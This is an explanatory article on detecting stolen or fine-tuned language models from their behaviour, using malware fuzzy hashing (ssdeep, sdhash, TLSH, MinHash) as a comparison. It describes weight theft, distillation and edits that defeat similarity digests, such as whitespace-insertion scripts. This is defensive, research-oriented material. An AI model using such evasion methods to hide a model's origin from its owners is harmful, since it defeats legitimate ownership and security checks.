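# Behavioural similarity digests for detecting stolen and fine-tuned language models: what malware fuzzy hashing can and cannot teach

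## Why look for a stolen model in its behaviour?

A behavioural similarity digest is a short summary of what a piece of software does, built so that similar behaviour yields similar summaries. Malware analysts use these digests to recognise malicious programs whose authors have altered them to evade virus scanners. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, present a similar problem. Someone who steals a model can change it slightly and sell access to it under another name. The original owner can question the suspect product over the internet but cannot inspect the model behind it. Researchers in model fingerprinting try to establish, often from the answers alone, whether one model descends from another.

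### What a thief takes

A language model consists of an architecture, the plan of its calculations, and weights, the numbers (usually billions) that fill in that plan. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, focused on the theft of weights because they embody everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models.

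A competitor who wanted to rebuild such a model honestly would have to pay for all of that again. By RAND's account, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An expert might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further, for instance to remove its refusals.

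Unlike other misuse, such a loss is permanent. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its API, the interface through which outside software queries its models. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing of it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It could not have cut off access to weights already copied to a thief's own disk. By 2024 RAND had identified at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The Mistral model appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face under the name Miqu. *Implicit Identity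 Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify models, uses it as its example of unauthorised redistribution.

Nobody outside the leading laboratories can say with confidence how likely the next theft is. RAND's study grades defences on five levels. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant for state-backed attackers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. In its own August risk report, however, Anthropic had placed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of unknown software flaws, outside the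 scope of its current safeguards, and had said that no frontier developer did better.

Anthropic is nevertheless spending heavily on the problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme, begun in early April, that reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights and set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also proposed classing the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". Detecting a stolen model after the theft matters to the extent that these defences fail.

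### Why the owner sees only answers

A frontier model takes up terabytes of storage and its customers expect to reach it at any hour, so developers usually keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an API. A thief who wants to make money from a stolen model has the same reasons to do this. *iSeal*, a paper by Xiong, Wu and colleagues on proving ownership of models, assumes that the thief obtains a proprietary model through an internal leak or a security breach and serves the copy as a public API for profit. The owner then has only black-box access, which means they can see what goes into the model and what comes out. White-box access would also show the weights and the model's internal states as it produces an answer. Liu and colleagues also recognise a grey-box case, in which the operator exposes limited internal information.

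A court could in principle order the suspect to open its servers. Xiong and colleagues argue against relying on that, since a company could falsely accuse a rival to get hold of its weights. Having a neutral expert inspect the servers under a duty of secrecy would meet part of this objection. Even so, an owner will probably need some behavioural evidence first, if only to justify asking for access.

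Behaviour is weaker evidence than weights in one respect, because whoever runs the suspect model controls every step between question and answer and can filter or rewrite the answers before anyone else sees them.

### What happens to a copied model

Most thieves would modify a model after stealing it. Honest companies also modify the freely released models they build on, and much of the research on fingerprinting uses these models as stand-ins for stolen ones. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, divides the usual changes into those that alter the weights and those that don't.

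Fine-tuning belongs to the first group. It trains the model further on new data, such as legal documents or customer-service transcripts, which changes the weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging corresponding weights. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, so the model can run on cheaper machines.

An operator can change a model's replies without changing its weights. One way is a system prompt, an instruction placed before every user's question. Telling the model to answer in one sentence, or in a particular brand's voice, can affect every reply. Retrieval-augmented generation has a similar effect because the operator's software looks up documents and adds them to the question. An auditor with black-box access who gets an unfamiliar answer therefore cannot easily tell whether the weights differ or only the text added to the question.

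Liu and colleagues separate ordinary adaptation from adversarial changes, which someone makes to erase or forge signs of a model's origin. Fine-tuning can be either, and a method that works despite ordinary adaptation may still fail against adversarial changes.

### Theft, distillation and substitution

Shao and colleagues' review defines descent in terms of weights. A suspect model is derived from a source model if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters" and, as a result, its behaviour. This covers exact, fine-tuned and quantised copies. The definition doesn't specify how much is "substantial", so it is unclear whether some merged models qualify.

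Shao and colleagues' definition excludes distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs without touching the teacher's weights. American security agencies still treat distillation as a serious problem. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports their warning that six China-based firms had used it in large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A student can resemble its teacher without inheriting any weights, and distilling a model calls for a different accusation from copying its weights. Liu and colleagues, however, list distillation among the transformations that a model's identity may have to survive, so a match between teacher and student could count as a success under their scheme and as a false alarm under Shao and colleagues' definition.

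*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, points out that a laboratory can gather its weights on secured servers, whereas its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. If a rival steals the techniques and trains a new model from scratch, there is even less to find, because the new model has no inherited weights.

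An API reseller may also advertise one model and quietly serve a cheaper one. The customer wants to know whether the model is exactly the one advertised, so the test should detect any change, whereas an owner looking for a stolen copy needs a test that tolerates change. The operator may be able to help the customer by installing a check on its own systems, which a thief is unlikely to do. For example, Anthropic's October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap described a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

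### Fingerprints and how to test them

A fingerprint is an identifying feature that a model already has, while a watermark is one that the owner plants, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. Shao and colleagues use the terms this way, as do Liu and colleagues, but many papers do not. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, call their own planted mark a "proactive" fingerprint and use "watermark" for marks in a model's output. The difference matters in practice because an owner must plant a watermark before the theft, whereas anyone can look for a fingerprint in a model already in circulation.

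Shao and colleagues reduce fingerprinting to two functions:

- Extract(source model) → fingerprint
- Verify(suspect model, fingerprint) → 1 or 0

Extract produces a compressed representation of whatever is distinctive about the source. Verify returns 1 if it finds something statistically similar in the suspect. With black-box access, a simple version of Extract sends the source a fixed list of questions, known as probes, and stores a summary of the answers. Verify sends the same probes to the suspect, summarises its answers, and returns 1 if the similarity between the two summaries passes a threshold. The formulation assumes that the owner already suspects a particular model, perhaps because of its performance or number of parameters, and doesn't cover how that suspicion arose.

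A test's true positive rate is the share of real derivatives it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of unrelated models it wrongly calls related. Lowering the threshold, the similarity score above which the test calls a model related, tends to raise both rates. Researchers often summarise a test's performance over all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.0.

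An invented example shows how a high AUC can mislead. Suppose a test compares fifteen models with the source. Five are derivatives, which all score between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten are unrelated. Nine of these score below 0.5, but the tenth scores 0.9 because its developer happened to use much the same training data as the source. The derivative scores higher in 45 of the 50 possible pairs of a derivative and an unrelated model, so the AUC is 0.90. But an owner who wants no false accusations among these models must set the threshold above 0.9, which misses all five derivatives. A threshold of 0.55 catches all five but also flags one of the ten unrelated models.

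When the result may lead to an accusation, a true positive rate at a stated, low false positive rate is more informative than an AUC. It is also harder to measure, because ten unrelated models are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1%, which takes hundreds.

### The comparison with malware

Malware analysts have worked with similarity scores and thresholds for much longer than people trying to detect stolen language models. They can make a digest from a program's bytes, such as a fuzzy hash, which changes only a little when the file does. They can also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records its actions, and make the digest from that record. The first method corresponds to a white-box fingerprint of a model's weights, and the second to a digest of the model's behaviour. When the suspect model sits behind an API, only the second is possible because the weights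 are out of reach.

| Malware analysis | Language models | Where the comparison may break |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Model | The analyst usually holds the program; the auditor does not hold the model |
| Sandbox run | Set of probes | The analyst controls the sandbox; the suspect's operator controls the API |
| Behaviour trace (the record of the program's actions) | Answers to the probes | A model can answer the same question differently each time |
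| Repacked variant (same program, new wrapping) | Fine-tuned copy | Repacking aims to preserve behaviour; fine-tuning aims to change it |
| Code that unrelated programs reuse | Training data that unrelated models share | An analyst can often isolate reused code; shared data may affect any answer |

The correspondence is a hypothesis, and it looks most likely to fail in the last two rows. For a behavioural digest to work as evidence of theft, a derivative's answers must stay closer to the source's than those of any independently trained model, after whatever fine-tuning, merging or prompting the thief has applied. It would count against the hypothesis if derivatives drifted as far from the source as independently trained models are, or if shared data or distillation brought independently trained models as close to the source as derivatives.

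## How does a fuzzy hash recognise an altered file?

The simplest way to recognise a known malicious program is by exact matching. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. An investigator with a list of hashes can quickly spot exact copies, but will miss a copy with even a trivial edit. Most Windows programs contain the sentence "This program cannot be run in DOS mode". Kornblum (2006) pointed out in *Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing* that changing "in" to "on" in that sentence gives the file an unrelated hash.

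A fuzzy hash, or similarity digest, tolerates such edits because it summarises only chosen features of the file. Three well-known designs, ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH, rely on different features and so fail on different edits.

### ssdeep: pieces in order

Kornblum adapted ssdeep from a spam detector by Andrew Tridgell. Cutting a file into blocks of, say, 512 bytes and hashing each one separately can limit the effect of an edit, since overwriting a byte changes only one hash. But inserting a byte at the start shifts every later byte by one, which changes the contents of every block.

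In ssdeep, the cuts depend on the file's content instead. A seven-byte window slides through the file, and at each position the program computes a number, called the rolling hash, from those seven bytes. If dividing that number by the block size *b* leaves a remainder of *b* − 1, the program ends a piece there. This happens about once every *b* bytes. After an insertion, the later cuts move along with the bytes around them, so the later pieces keep their contents.

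The program hashes each piece and keeps only the last six bits of the result, which it writes as one of 64 characters. These characters, in order, form the digest. Kornblum aimed for about 64 of them whatever the file's length, so the block size grows with the length *n* in bytes:

*b* = 3 × 2^⌊log₂(*n* / (64 × 3))⌋

The brackets mean "round down", and 3 is the smallest block size allowed. For a file of 100,000 bytes, *n*/192 is about 521 and its logarithm is 9.02, which rounds down to 9. The block size is therefore 3 × 512 = 1,536, and the file has about 65 pieces. Jakobs, Lambertz and Hilgert (2022) note in *ssdeeper* that the released program differs slightly from the paper. It rounds up, here to 3,072, which gives about 33 pieces, and falls back to 1,536 if this produces fewer than 32 characters.

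Overwriting one byte in the middle of a piece changes that piece's character, unless the new hash happens to end in the same six bits, which has a 1 in 64 chance. The other characters stay the same. If the edit creates or destroys a cut, it can also affect the neighbouring piece, but Kornblum puts the limit at two characters. Overwriting a continuous stretch of 5,000 bytes would typically change only four or five characters.

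To compare two digests, the program works out their edit distance *e*, the cheapest way of turning one string into the other. According to Jakobs and colleagues, it charges 1 for inserting or deleting a character and 2 for substituting one. For digests of lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂, Kornblum's formula then gives:

score = 100 − 100 × *e* / (*l*₁ + *l*₂)

One substituted character in 65 gives a score of about 98, and two give about 97. *Optimizing ssDeep for use at scale* (Wallace, 2015) prints a real pair of digests that differ only at their ends and score 97. A third digest scores 0 against both.

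The program cannot compare digests made with different block sizes, because they describe different sets of pieces. Each digest therefore includes a second string, made with twice the block size, which allows some comparison between files of different lengths. Jakobs and colleagues consider a comparison unlikely to work when one file is more than four times as long as the other.

ssdeep preserves the order of a file's pieces, and it copes well with edits concentrated in one place. Small edits scattered through the file defeat it. To save time, the program returns 0 unless the two digests share a run of seven characters, and Jakobs and colleagues point out that changing every seventh piece removes all such runs. In the 65-piece example, nine well-placed bytes out of 100,000 would be enough.

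A high score can also be misleading. Jakobs and colleagues cut 66,870 fragments from 4,458 real files and found that ssdeep often gave a fragment a score of 100 against its original. They attribute this partly to the limit on the digest's length, which can make ssdeep merge several pieces into one character. Any edit to the merged part then changes at most one character.

### sdhash: rare fragments

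Roussev (2010), in *Data Fingerprinting with Similarity Digests*, set out to select the fragments of a file that are least likely to occur in other files. His program, sdhash, examines every sequence of 64 bytes, including overlapping ones, and selects some of them in three steps:

1. It computes each sequence's entropy, a measure of how varied its bytes are.
2. It ranks the sequence by how rare that entropy value was in a 600-megabyte sample of mixed files.
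3. It slides a window along the ranks, gives a point to the rarest sequence in each window, and keeps the sequences that collect enough points.

In Roussev's worked example, with a window of eight and a threshold of four points, the program keeps two of 18 sequences. It also discards sequences with very low or very high entropy, because either kind could make unrelated files match. Those with very low entropy are often runs of zeros, which made up much of the 8% of his document data that had no entropy. Those with very high entropy are often standard tables that many JPEG images share.

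The program stores the selected sequences in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, here 2,048, that all start at zero. To add a sequence, the program hashes it, derives five positions from the hash and sets those bits to one. After 128 sequences it starts a new filter. Two filters that hold many of the same sequences have many of the same bits set, so the program counts the bits set in both, disregards the number that chance could explain, and converts the rest to a score from 0 to 100. To compare two digests, it scores each filter in the shorter one against every filter in the longer one, keeps the highest score for each, and averages those scores.

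Since a filter can match any other filter, sections of a file can change places with little effect on the score. Raff and Nicholas (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, attribute sdhash's advantage over ssdeep to this property, which matters for executable files because their contents can appear in almost any order. However, the digest grows with the file. One of Roussev's examples filled 10,858 filters, or about 2.8 megabytes. Frequent small edits also defeat sdhash, since a change at least once every 64 bytes leaves no sequence intact.

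### TLSH: the overall distribution

The security company Trend Micro developed TLSH (Trend Micro Locality Sensitive Hash), whose digest describes how often short byte patterns occur across the whole file. According to the project's GitHub page, the program slides a five-byte window through the file and takes six triplets of bytes, not necessarily adjacent, at each position. It hashes each triplet to one of 128 counters, called buckets, and adds one to that bucket.

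A file of 100,000 bytes produces almost 600,000 triplets, or about 4,700 per bucket. The program then finds the three quartile points that divide the 128 counts into four equal groups, and records each bucket's group in two bits, for a total of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. A header holds a checksum, the approximate file length and the ratios between the quartile points. Including the header and a version number, the digest always has 72 characters.

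Changing one byte affects five windows and therefore at most 30 triplets. With thousands of counts in each bucket, only buckets very close to a quartile point are likely to change group.

TLSH reports a distance, so a low number means a close match. It compares two digests bucket by bucket, adds up the differences between the buckets' groups, and then adds the differences between the headers. The total can exceed 1,000. Moving a function to another part of a program hardly changes the bucket counts, but adding a lot of material with different byte patterns changes them noticeably.

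A search program can skip most of a large database by assuming that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. The designers' website, TLSH (2021), describes this distance as a true metric, which would always follow that rule, but *Trie Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset malware forensics* (2025) shows that TLSH distances sometimes break it. A search that relies on the rule can therefore miss close matches.

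### Which edits defeat which digest

*Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests*, by Oliver, Forman and Cheng, contains the fullest set of attacks on all three. They worked at Trend Micro, and Oliver helped to design TLSH, so they had an interest in the result. In one experiment they made random edits, such as swapping lines or replacing characters, to 500 text and web files, and at each step kept whichever edit weakened the match most. For files of 20,000 to 40,000 bytes, this defeated ssdeep every time, after about eight edits on average. It defeated sdhash 97% of the time, after about 45 edits, and TLSH only 3% of the time.

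Some edits defeated the hashes without affecting how the file could be used. A one-line script that added a space after semicolons and opening braces at the ends of lines defeated both ssdeep and sdhash on every source-code project tested. The compiler ignores those spaces and produces an identical program.

They also altered the source code of C4.5, a machine-learning program, without changing what it did, and compared the compiled versions. These are some of the results:

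| Change to the source code | ssdeep score | sdhash score | TLSH distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering functions in one file | 71 | 79 | 9 |
| Adding random data to three files | 60 | 70 | 11 |
| Splitting text strings in one file | 33 | 24 | 13 |
| Reordering "or" conditions in five files | 0 | 25 | 26 |
| Adding string variables to 14 files | 0 | 1 | 62 |

A small change to the source code can alter many parts of the compiled file, probably because it moves later code to new addresses and the compiler must update references to them throughout the program. Both ssdeep and sdhash handle such scattered edits badly.

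Whether TLSH still matched the program after the last change depends on the threshold. Oliver and colleagues counted any distance up to 85 as a match. They had compared 1,975 Linux programs, and about 1% of the pairs matched at that threshold, but pairs near it were almost always unrelated. At a stricter threshold of 52, about 0.1% matched, and pairs near the threshold were very likely related. The altered C4.5 had a distance of 62, so it would not have matched at the stricter threshold. TLSH still did better than sdhash, which missed the altered program even at a threshold as loose as TLSH's 85.

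### Comparisons on real files

How these digests rank depends on the files and the task. Roussev's own follow-up, *An evaluation of forensic similarity hashes* (2011), found sdhash better than ssdeep in every scenario it tested, both at finding related files and at avoiding false matches. *Forensic Malware Analysis*, by Sarantinos, Benzaïd and colleagues, also favoured sdhash. Among 856 samples from one malware family, ssdeep linked 482 to at least one other sample, while sdhash linked 795 at a threshold of 21. Because all the samples came from one family, this test cannot show how often either digest would link unrelated programs.

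Göbel, Uhlig and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *FRASHER*. They shortened, compressed or partly overwrote files, or mixed them with others, then searched for the originals. In their tests, sdhash was ineffective for most file types, and ssdeep and TLSH were of limited use. MRSH-v2 performed best. Like ssdeep, it cuts a file into pieces according to content, but it stores them in Bloom filters.

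Fuzzy hashing can give a poor result because of how a program compares digests, even when the digests contain useful information. *Combining AI and AM* (Uhlig, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to tell from a file's digest whether the file contained a known fragment. The transformer was right for 93% of JavaScript files. The standard comparisons for ssdeep and TLSH were right for 50%, no better than guessing if half the files contained the fragment. But the transformer had an advantage, because its training examples contained the fragment it had to find.

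In *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means*, Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues (2025) tried to group malware into families using ssdeep, TLSH and IMPHash. IMPHash is an ordinary hash of the list of outside functions a Windows program uses. The samples were Windows programs collected from January to March 2024. The researchers turned each digest into a list of numbers and used K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups around central points.

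TLSH and IMPHash gave clearer groups than ssdeep, which separated only a few families well, such as njRAT and WannaCry. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, was highest at six groups for both ssdeep and TLSH. The evidence that the groups matched families is mostly visual. K-means used straight-line distance instead of ssdeep's edit distance, so ssdeep's weaker results may partly come from converting its hashes to numbers.

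### Fixed digests and learned embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for an item. Items the model treats as similar get nearby lists. Like a TLSH digest, an embedding can have a fixed length. But TLSH's designers chose its features and rules in advance, and anyone who runs the same version on the same file gets the same digest. An embedding's features come from training, so retraining the model can change them, and old and new embeddings may then not be comparable.

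Prasad and Chawla (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, compared several embeddings with ssdeep on EMBER, a dataset describing a million Windows files. For each file they found the 100 nearest neighbours and counted how many had the same label, malicious or benign:

| Method | Neighbours with the same label, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| ssdeep | 40 |
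| Decision trees trained to detect malware | 72 |
| Autoencoder | 79 |
| Neural network trained to detect malware | 95 |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This one reduced each file's description to eight numbers without using the labels. The neural network in the last row produced 128 numbers and had learned from the labels, which helps explain its lead.

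The gap between ssdeep and the rest is less informative than it looks. Half the labelled files were malicious and half benign, so about 50 of 100 random neighbours would have the right label. ssdeep may have fallen below that because it gives most pairs a score of 0 and so often returns fewer than 100 neighbours. The paper also acknowledges that a direct comparison with ssdeep or TLSH is impossible because EMBER contains only extracted features, not the files. This is hard to reconcile with its ssdeep results.

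Even without these problems, the test would not measure whether one program derives from another. An embedding does well on it by placing two unrelated trojans by different authors together, because both are malicious, but this would be a false match when tracing copies.

### Stability depends on the features

A digest is stable only under changes that leave its chosen features alone. IMPHash, for example, is an exact hash of the list of functions a program imports. Someone can rewrite much of the program's code without affecting its IMPHash, as long as that list stays the same, but reordering the list changes the hash completely.

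The features must also be uncommon in unrelated files. *On criteria for evaluating similarity digest schemes* (2015) points out that unrelated programs can match because they contain the same code. Roussev's entropy filter partly solves this problem by removing common material before the comparison.

By the same rule, ssdeep would be poor at recognising a fine-tuned copy of a language model, even if an investigator had its weights. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Kornblum's formula would cut it into about 70 pieces, each containing about 100 million weights. Changing one weight in every piece would alter almost the whole digest, and ordinary fine-tuning can change nearly all the weights. A useful white-box fingerprint therefore needs features that survive many small numerical changes.

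Malware authors often change a program's bytes just as thoroughly by compressing or encrypting it and attaching a small routine that unpacks it when it runs. Oliver and colleagues do not expect any of the three digests to match the packed file to the original, because almost none of the original byte patterns remain. Packing does not change what the program does, so a digest of its behaviour in a sandbox may still match.

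## How is a digest made from what a program does?

Packing does not change a program's behaviour, because the original code must be restored in memory before it can run. Since one malicious program can appear as thousands of different files, analysts also compare what files do when they run.

Vouvoutsis, Casino and Patsakis (2022) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Binary Emulation in Malware Classification* that members of a malware family can be functionally identical even when their files differ greatly. They regard a program's calls to the operating system as especially persistent evidence. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, an ordinary program has to call functions that the operating system provides, known collectively as its API (the same term covers the interface through which customers query a language model). A malware author can disguise the code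 leading up to a call, but the program still has to make some call to write a file.

The Allaple worm, for example, combines its own code with random numbers whenever it copies itself, so the copies differ as files. In *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering*, Bayer, Milani Comparetti and colleagues ran a large malware collection and grouped the samples by behaviour. Their system put 1,289 Allaple samples in one group and 717 in another. Every sample in the first group copied itself to a file called urdvxc.exe in a Windows system folder, and none in the second did. Manual inspection confirmed that the groups were two variants, which anti-virus scanners had named inconsistently.

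### From a run to a digest

Most systems of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the program in a sandbox for a limited time.
2. Record its calls, along with details such as the names of files. This record is the behaviour trace.
3. Replace the calls with broader terms, so that different ways of doing the same thing look alike.
4. Turn the result into features, which may be short sequences of actions or an unordered set of them.
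5. Condense the features into a digest.
6. Compare the digest with those of other programs.

Sandboxes commonly record calls by hooking, which means overwriting the start of each Windows function with a jump to the sandbox's own code. That code logs the call and then lets the function proceed. Bayer and colleagues instead ran each sample inside Anubis, which simulates a whole PC and monitors it from outside. Vouvoutsis and colleagues used a lighter emulator that imitates only the parts of Windows a program needs. It processed 71,536 programs in an average of 10.5 seconds each. It also avoided the noise of a full sandbox, which records many calls from Windows' own processes.

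Raw traces are hard to compare because programs that do the same thing can produce different traces. In an example from Bayer and colleagues, one program reads 256 bytes with a single call, while another reads them one byte at a time with 256 calls. A program's author can also change its trace by adding irrelevant calls. The third step, abstraction, is meant to remove such differences.

### Calls as letters

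Perhaps the most direct way to digest a trace is to write it as text and apply a fuzzy hash designed for files. Gupta, Sharma and Kaur (2018), in *Malware Characterization Using Windows API Call Sequences*, did this with ssdeep. They ran each sample for 30 seconds on a Windows XP virtual machine and recorded its calls to 534 functions. To write the calls as text, they sorted the functions into 26 categories by purpose and gave each category a letter. For example, the letter I covers 13 functions that write to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. K covers 10 functions that start a process, and T covers 70 that communicate over a network. When a program made the same call several times in a row, they kept only one.

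One worm's trace begins ZLMLZLMLRLZLZLSJLQ. Z stands for requesting system information, L for reading data about processes and M for changing a process's memory. A second worm's trace begins with the same 18 letters and then diverges. The digests that Gupta and colleagues print for these worms share a run of 25 characters. At the block size used, each character represents about 24 letters, so the run covers roughly 600 letters of each trace. As with files, a few insertions near the start of a trace do not change the later pieces.

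The study covered five classes of malware, with 520 samples of each:

- Worms copy themselves to other machines.
- Backdoors let an outsider connect to the machine.
- Trojan-droppers carry other malicious programs inside them.
- Trojan-downloaders fetch such programs from the internet.
- Trojan-spies steal passwords and personal data.

Gupta and colleagues stored digests for 400 samples of each class and used the remaining 120 for testing. They compared each test sample with all 2,000 stored digests, averaged the scores for each class, and assigned the sample to the class with the highest average.

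| Class | Average score with own class | Highest average with another class | Accuracy, this class against the rest | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 25.3 | 7.6 | 96.3% | 2.2% |
| Backdoor | 22.1 | 5.4 | 92.7% | 4.5% |
| Trojan-dropper | 24.8 | 10.6 | 93.7% | 3.9% |
| Trojan-downloader | 27.7 | 7.6 | 96.0% | 2.5% |
| Trojan-spy | 26.6 | 10.6 | 95.3% | 2.9% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Each one measures how often the method correctly answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sample is a worm, and always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time. A misclassified sample counts as two errors, a miss for its own class and a false alarm for another. The figures therefore imply that the method misclassified 78 of the 600 test samples and chose the right class for the other 87%.

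The average scores are also oddly symmetric. Test worms averaged 5.42 against stored backdoors, and test backdoors averaged 5.42 against stored worms. Every other pair of classes shows the same symmetry. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the test and stored samples were different, so the averages may not measure quite what the paper states.

A bigger problem for tracing copies is that a match between unrelated programs counts as a success if they have the same label, as it did in Prasad and Chawla's test of embeddings. The average scores of about 25 probably mix many zeros from unrelated programs with some high scores from close relatives. One 15-letter sequence appeared in 59% of the backdoors and in no other class, which suggests that many of the backdoors shared code.

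Mohaisen, Alrawi and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea on malware families. They represented network events as letters and trained a classifier on n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive letters). With eleven families, the classifier was right 83% to 94% of the time. Adding other features raised accuracy to as much as 98.8%.

### Sets of objects and operations

A string of letters depends on the order of calls, which an author can often change without affecting what the program does. Bayer and colleagues largely ignored order. They described each program by the objects it used, such as files, registry keys and network connections, and the operations it performed on them. Their system maps 130 Windows functions to 55 operations. For instance, two similar Windows functions for creating a process both become "create".

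The resulting behavioural profile records that a program wrote to a certain file, but not how many times. This discards some information, but it also prevents an author from changing the profile just by adding extra writes to the same file.

Malware often chooses file names at random or derives them from the date. Bayer and colleagues used taint tracking, which labels data that a program receives from the operating system and follows the labels as the program copies or changes the data. If a file name comes from the random number generator, their system replaces it with a standard placeholder, so two runs that produce different random names can still match.

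Taint tracking also adds to the profile how data moves between objects and what the program compares that data with. The data's movement can reveal that a worm is sending its own code over the network. The comparisons in one keylogger's profile included the names of 98 programs, among them anti-virus products and firewalls, that the keylogger looked for in the list of software set to start with Windows.

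The system then turns each entry in the profile into a feature, such as "created C:\Windows\sample.exe". Samples had more than a thousand features on average. Bayer and colleagues discarded any feature that occurred in only one sample, since it could not help match that sample with another.

### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

To compare two sets of features, Bayer and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

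*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose two programs share seven features, and the first has two others while the second has one. They have ten different features between them, so their similarity is 7/10, or 0.7. Similarity ranges from 0, for sets with no features in common, to 1, for identical sets.

MinHash estimates this number from short digests. Suppose we shuffle a list of every feature in the collection and record, for each program, the first feature on the shuffled list that the program has. Each of the ten features in the example is equally likely to come before the other nine. If the one that comes first is among the seven shared features, both programs get the same entry. If not, they get different entries. The chance of agreement is therefore 7 in 10, which equals the Jaccard similarity.

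Repeating this with 100 shuffles gives each program a digest of 100 entries, and the share of entries on which two digests agree estimates the programs' similarity. If the true similarity is 0.7, the estimate will usually be within about 0.09 of it. To save computation, real systems replace each shuffle with a different hash function and keep the feature with the lowest hash.

### Banding

Even with short digests, comparing every pair takes too long for a large collection. Bayer and colleagues had 75,692 samples, or almost 2.9 billion pairs. They used locality-sensitive hashing, which makes similar items likely to receive the same hash. With MinHash, the usual method is to divide each digest into *b* bands of *r* entries and compare two programs only if they agree on every entry in at least one band.

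If two programs have similarity *s*, they agree on one entry with probability *s* and on all the entries in a band with probability *s*^*r*. They fail to match in that band with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and in all *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance that the system finds the pair is therefore:

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

A digest of 100 entries can be divided into 20 bands of five. A pair with similarity 0.7 has a 0.7⁵ chance, or about 0.168, of matching in a given band. The chance that it matches in none of the 20 bands is (1 − 0.168)²⁰, or about 0.025, so the system finds the pair about 97% of the time. For a pair with similarity 0.3, the chance of matching in a given band is only 0.0024, and the system finds the pair about 5% of the time.

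Bayer and colleagues used longer bands and more of them, with ten entries in each of 90 bands. The formula gives these results:

| Similarity | Chance of finding the pair, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of finding the pair, 90 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 92% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Longer bands exclude more dissimilar pairs, and adding bands catches similar pairs that would otherwise be missed. The system can find matching bands by sorting them instead of examining every pair.

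On the full collection, this left about 66.5 million pairs to check, or 2.3% of the total. The system calculated the exact similarity of each pair and discarded the roughly 14% that scored below 0.7. It then grouped the samples by single linkage, which puts two samples in the same cluster if a chain of sufficiently similar pairs connects them. A pair that banding misses can therefore still end up in the same cluster, but a long chain can also join samples that are not very similar.

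After the sandbox runs were finished, the rest of the process took 2 hours and 18 minutes on one processor. Bayer and colleagues estimate that an earlier method that compared every pair would have needed 995 hours for the comparisons alone.

### How well the clusters matched known families

To measure accuracy, Bayer and colleagues needed samples from known families, so they scanned 14,212 samples with six anti-virus programs and kept the 2,658 for which most of the programs agreed on the family. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, their system sorted these into 87 clusters, compared with 84 in the reference grouping.

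Its precision, the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their cluster, was 0.984. Its recall, the share of samples that fall in the cluster holding the largest part of their family, was 0.930. Putting every sample in its own cluster would give perfect precision and poor recall, while putting them all in one cluster would do the opposite.

They also tested how much the profiles contributed by applying Jaccard similarity to less processed records of the same samples. For each kind of record, they chose the threshold that gave the best results:

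| What the features describe | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw system calls | 0.874 | 0.750 |
| Lasting changes to the system, new processes and basic network activity | 0.971 | 0.825 |
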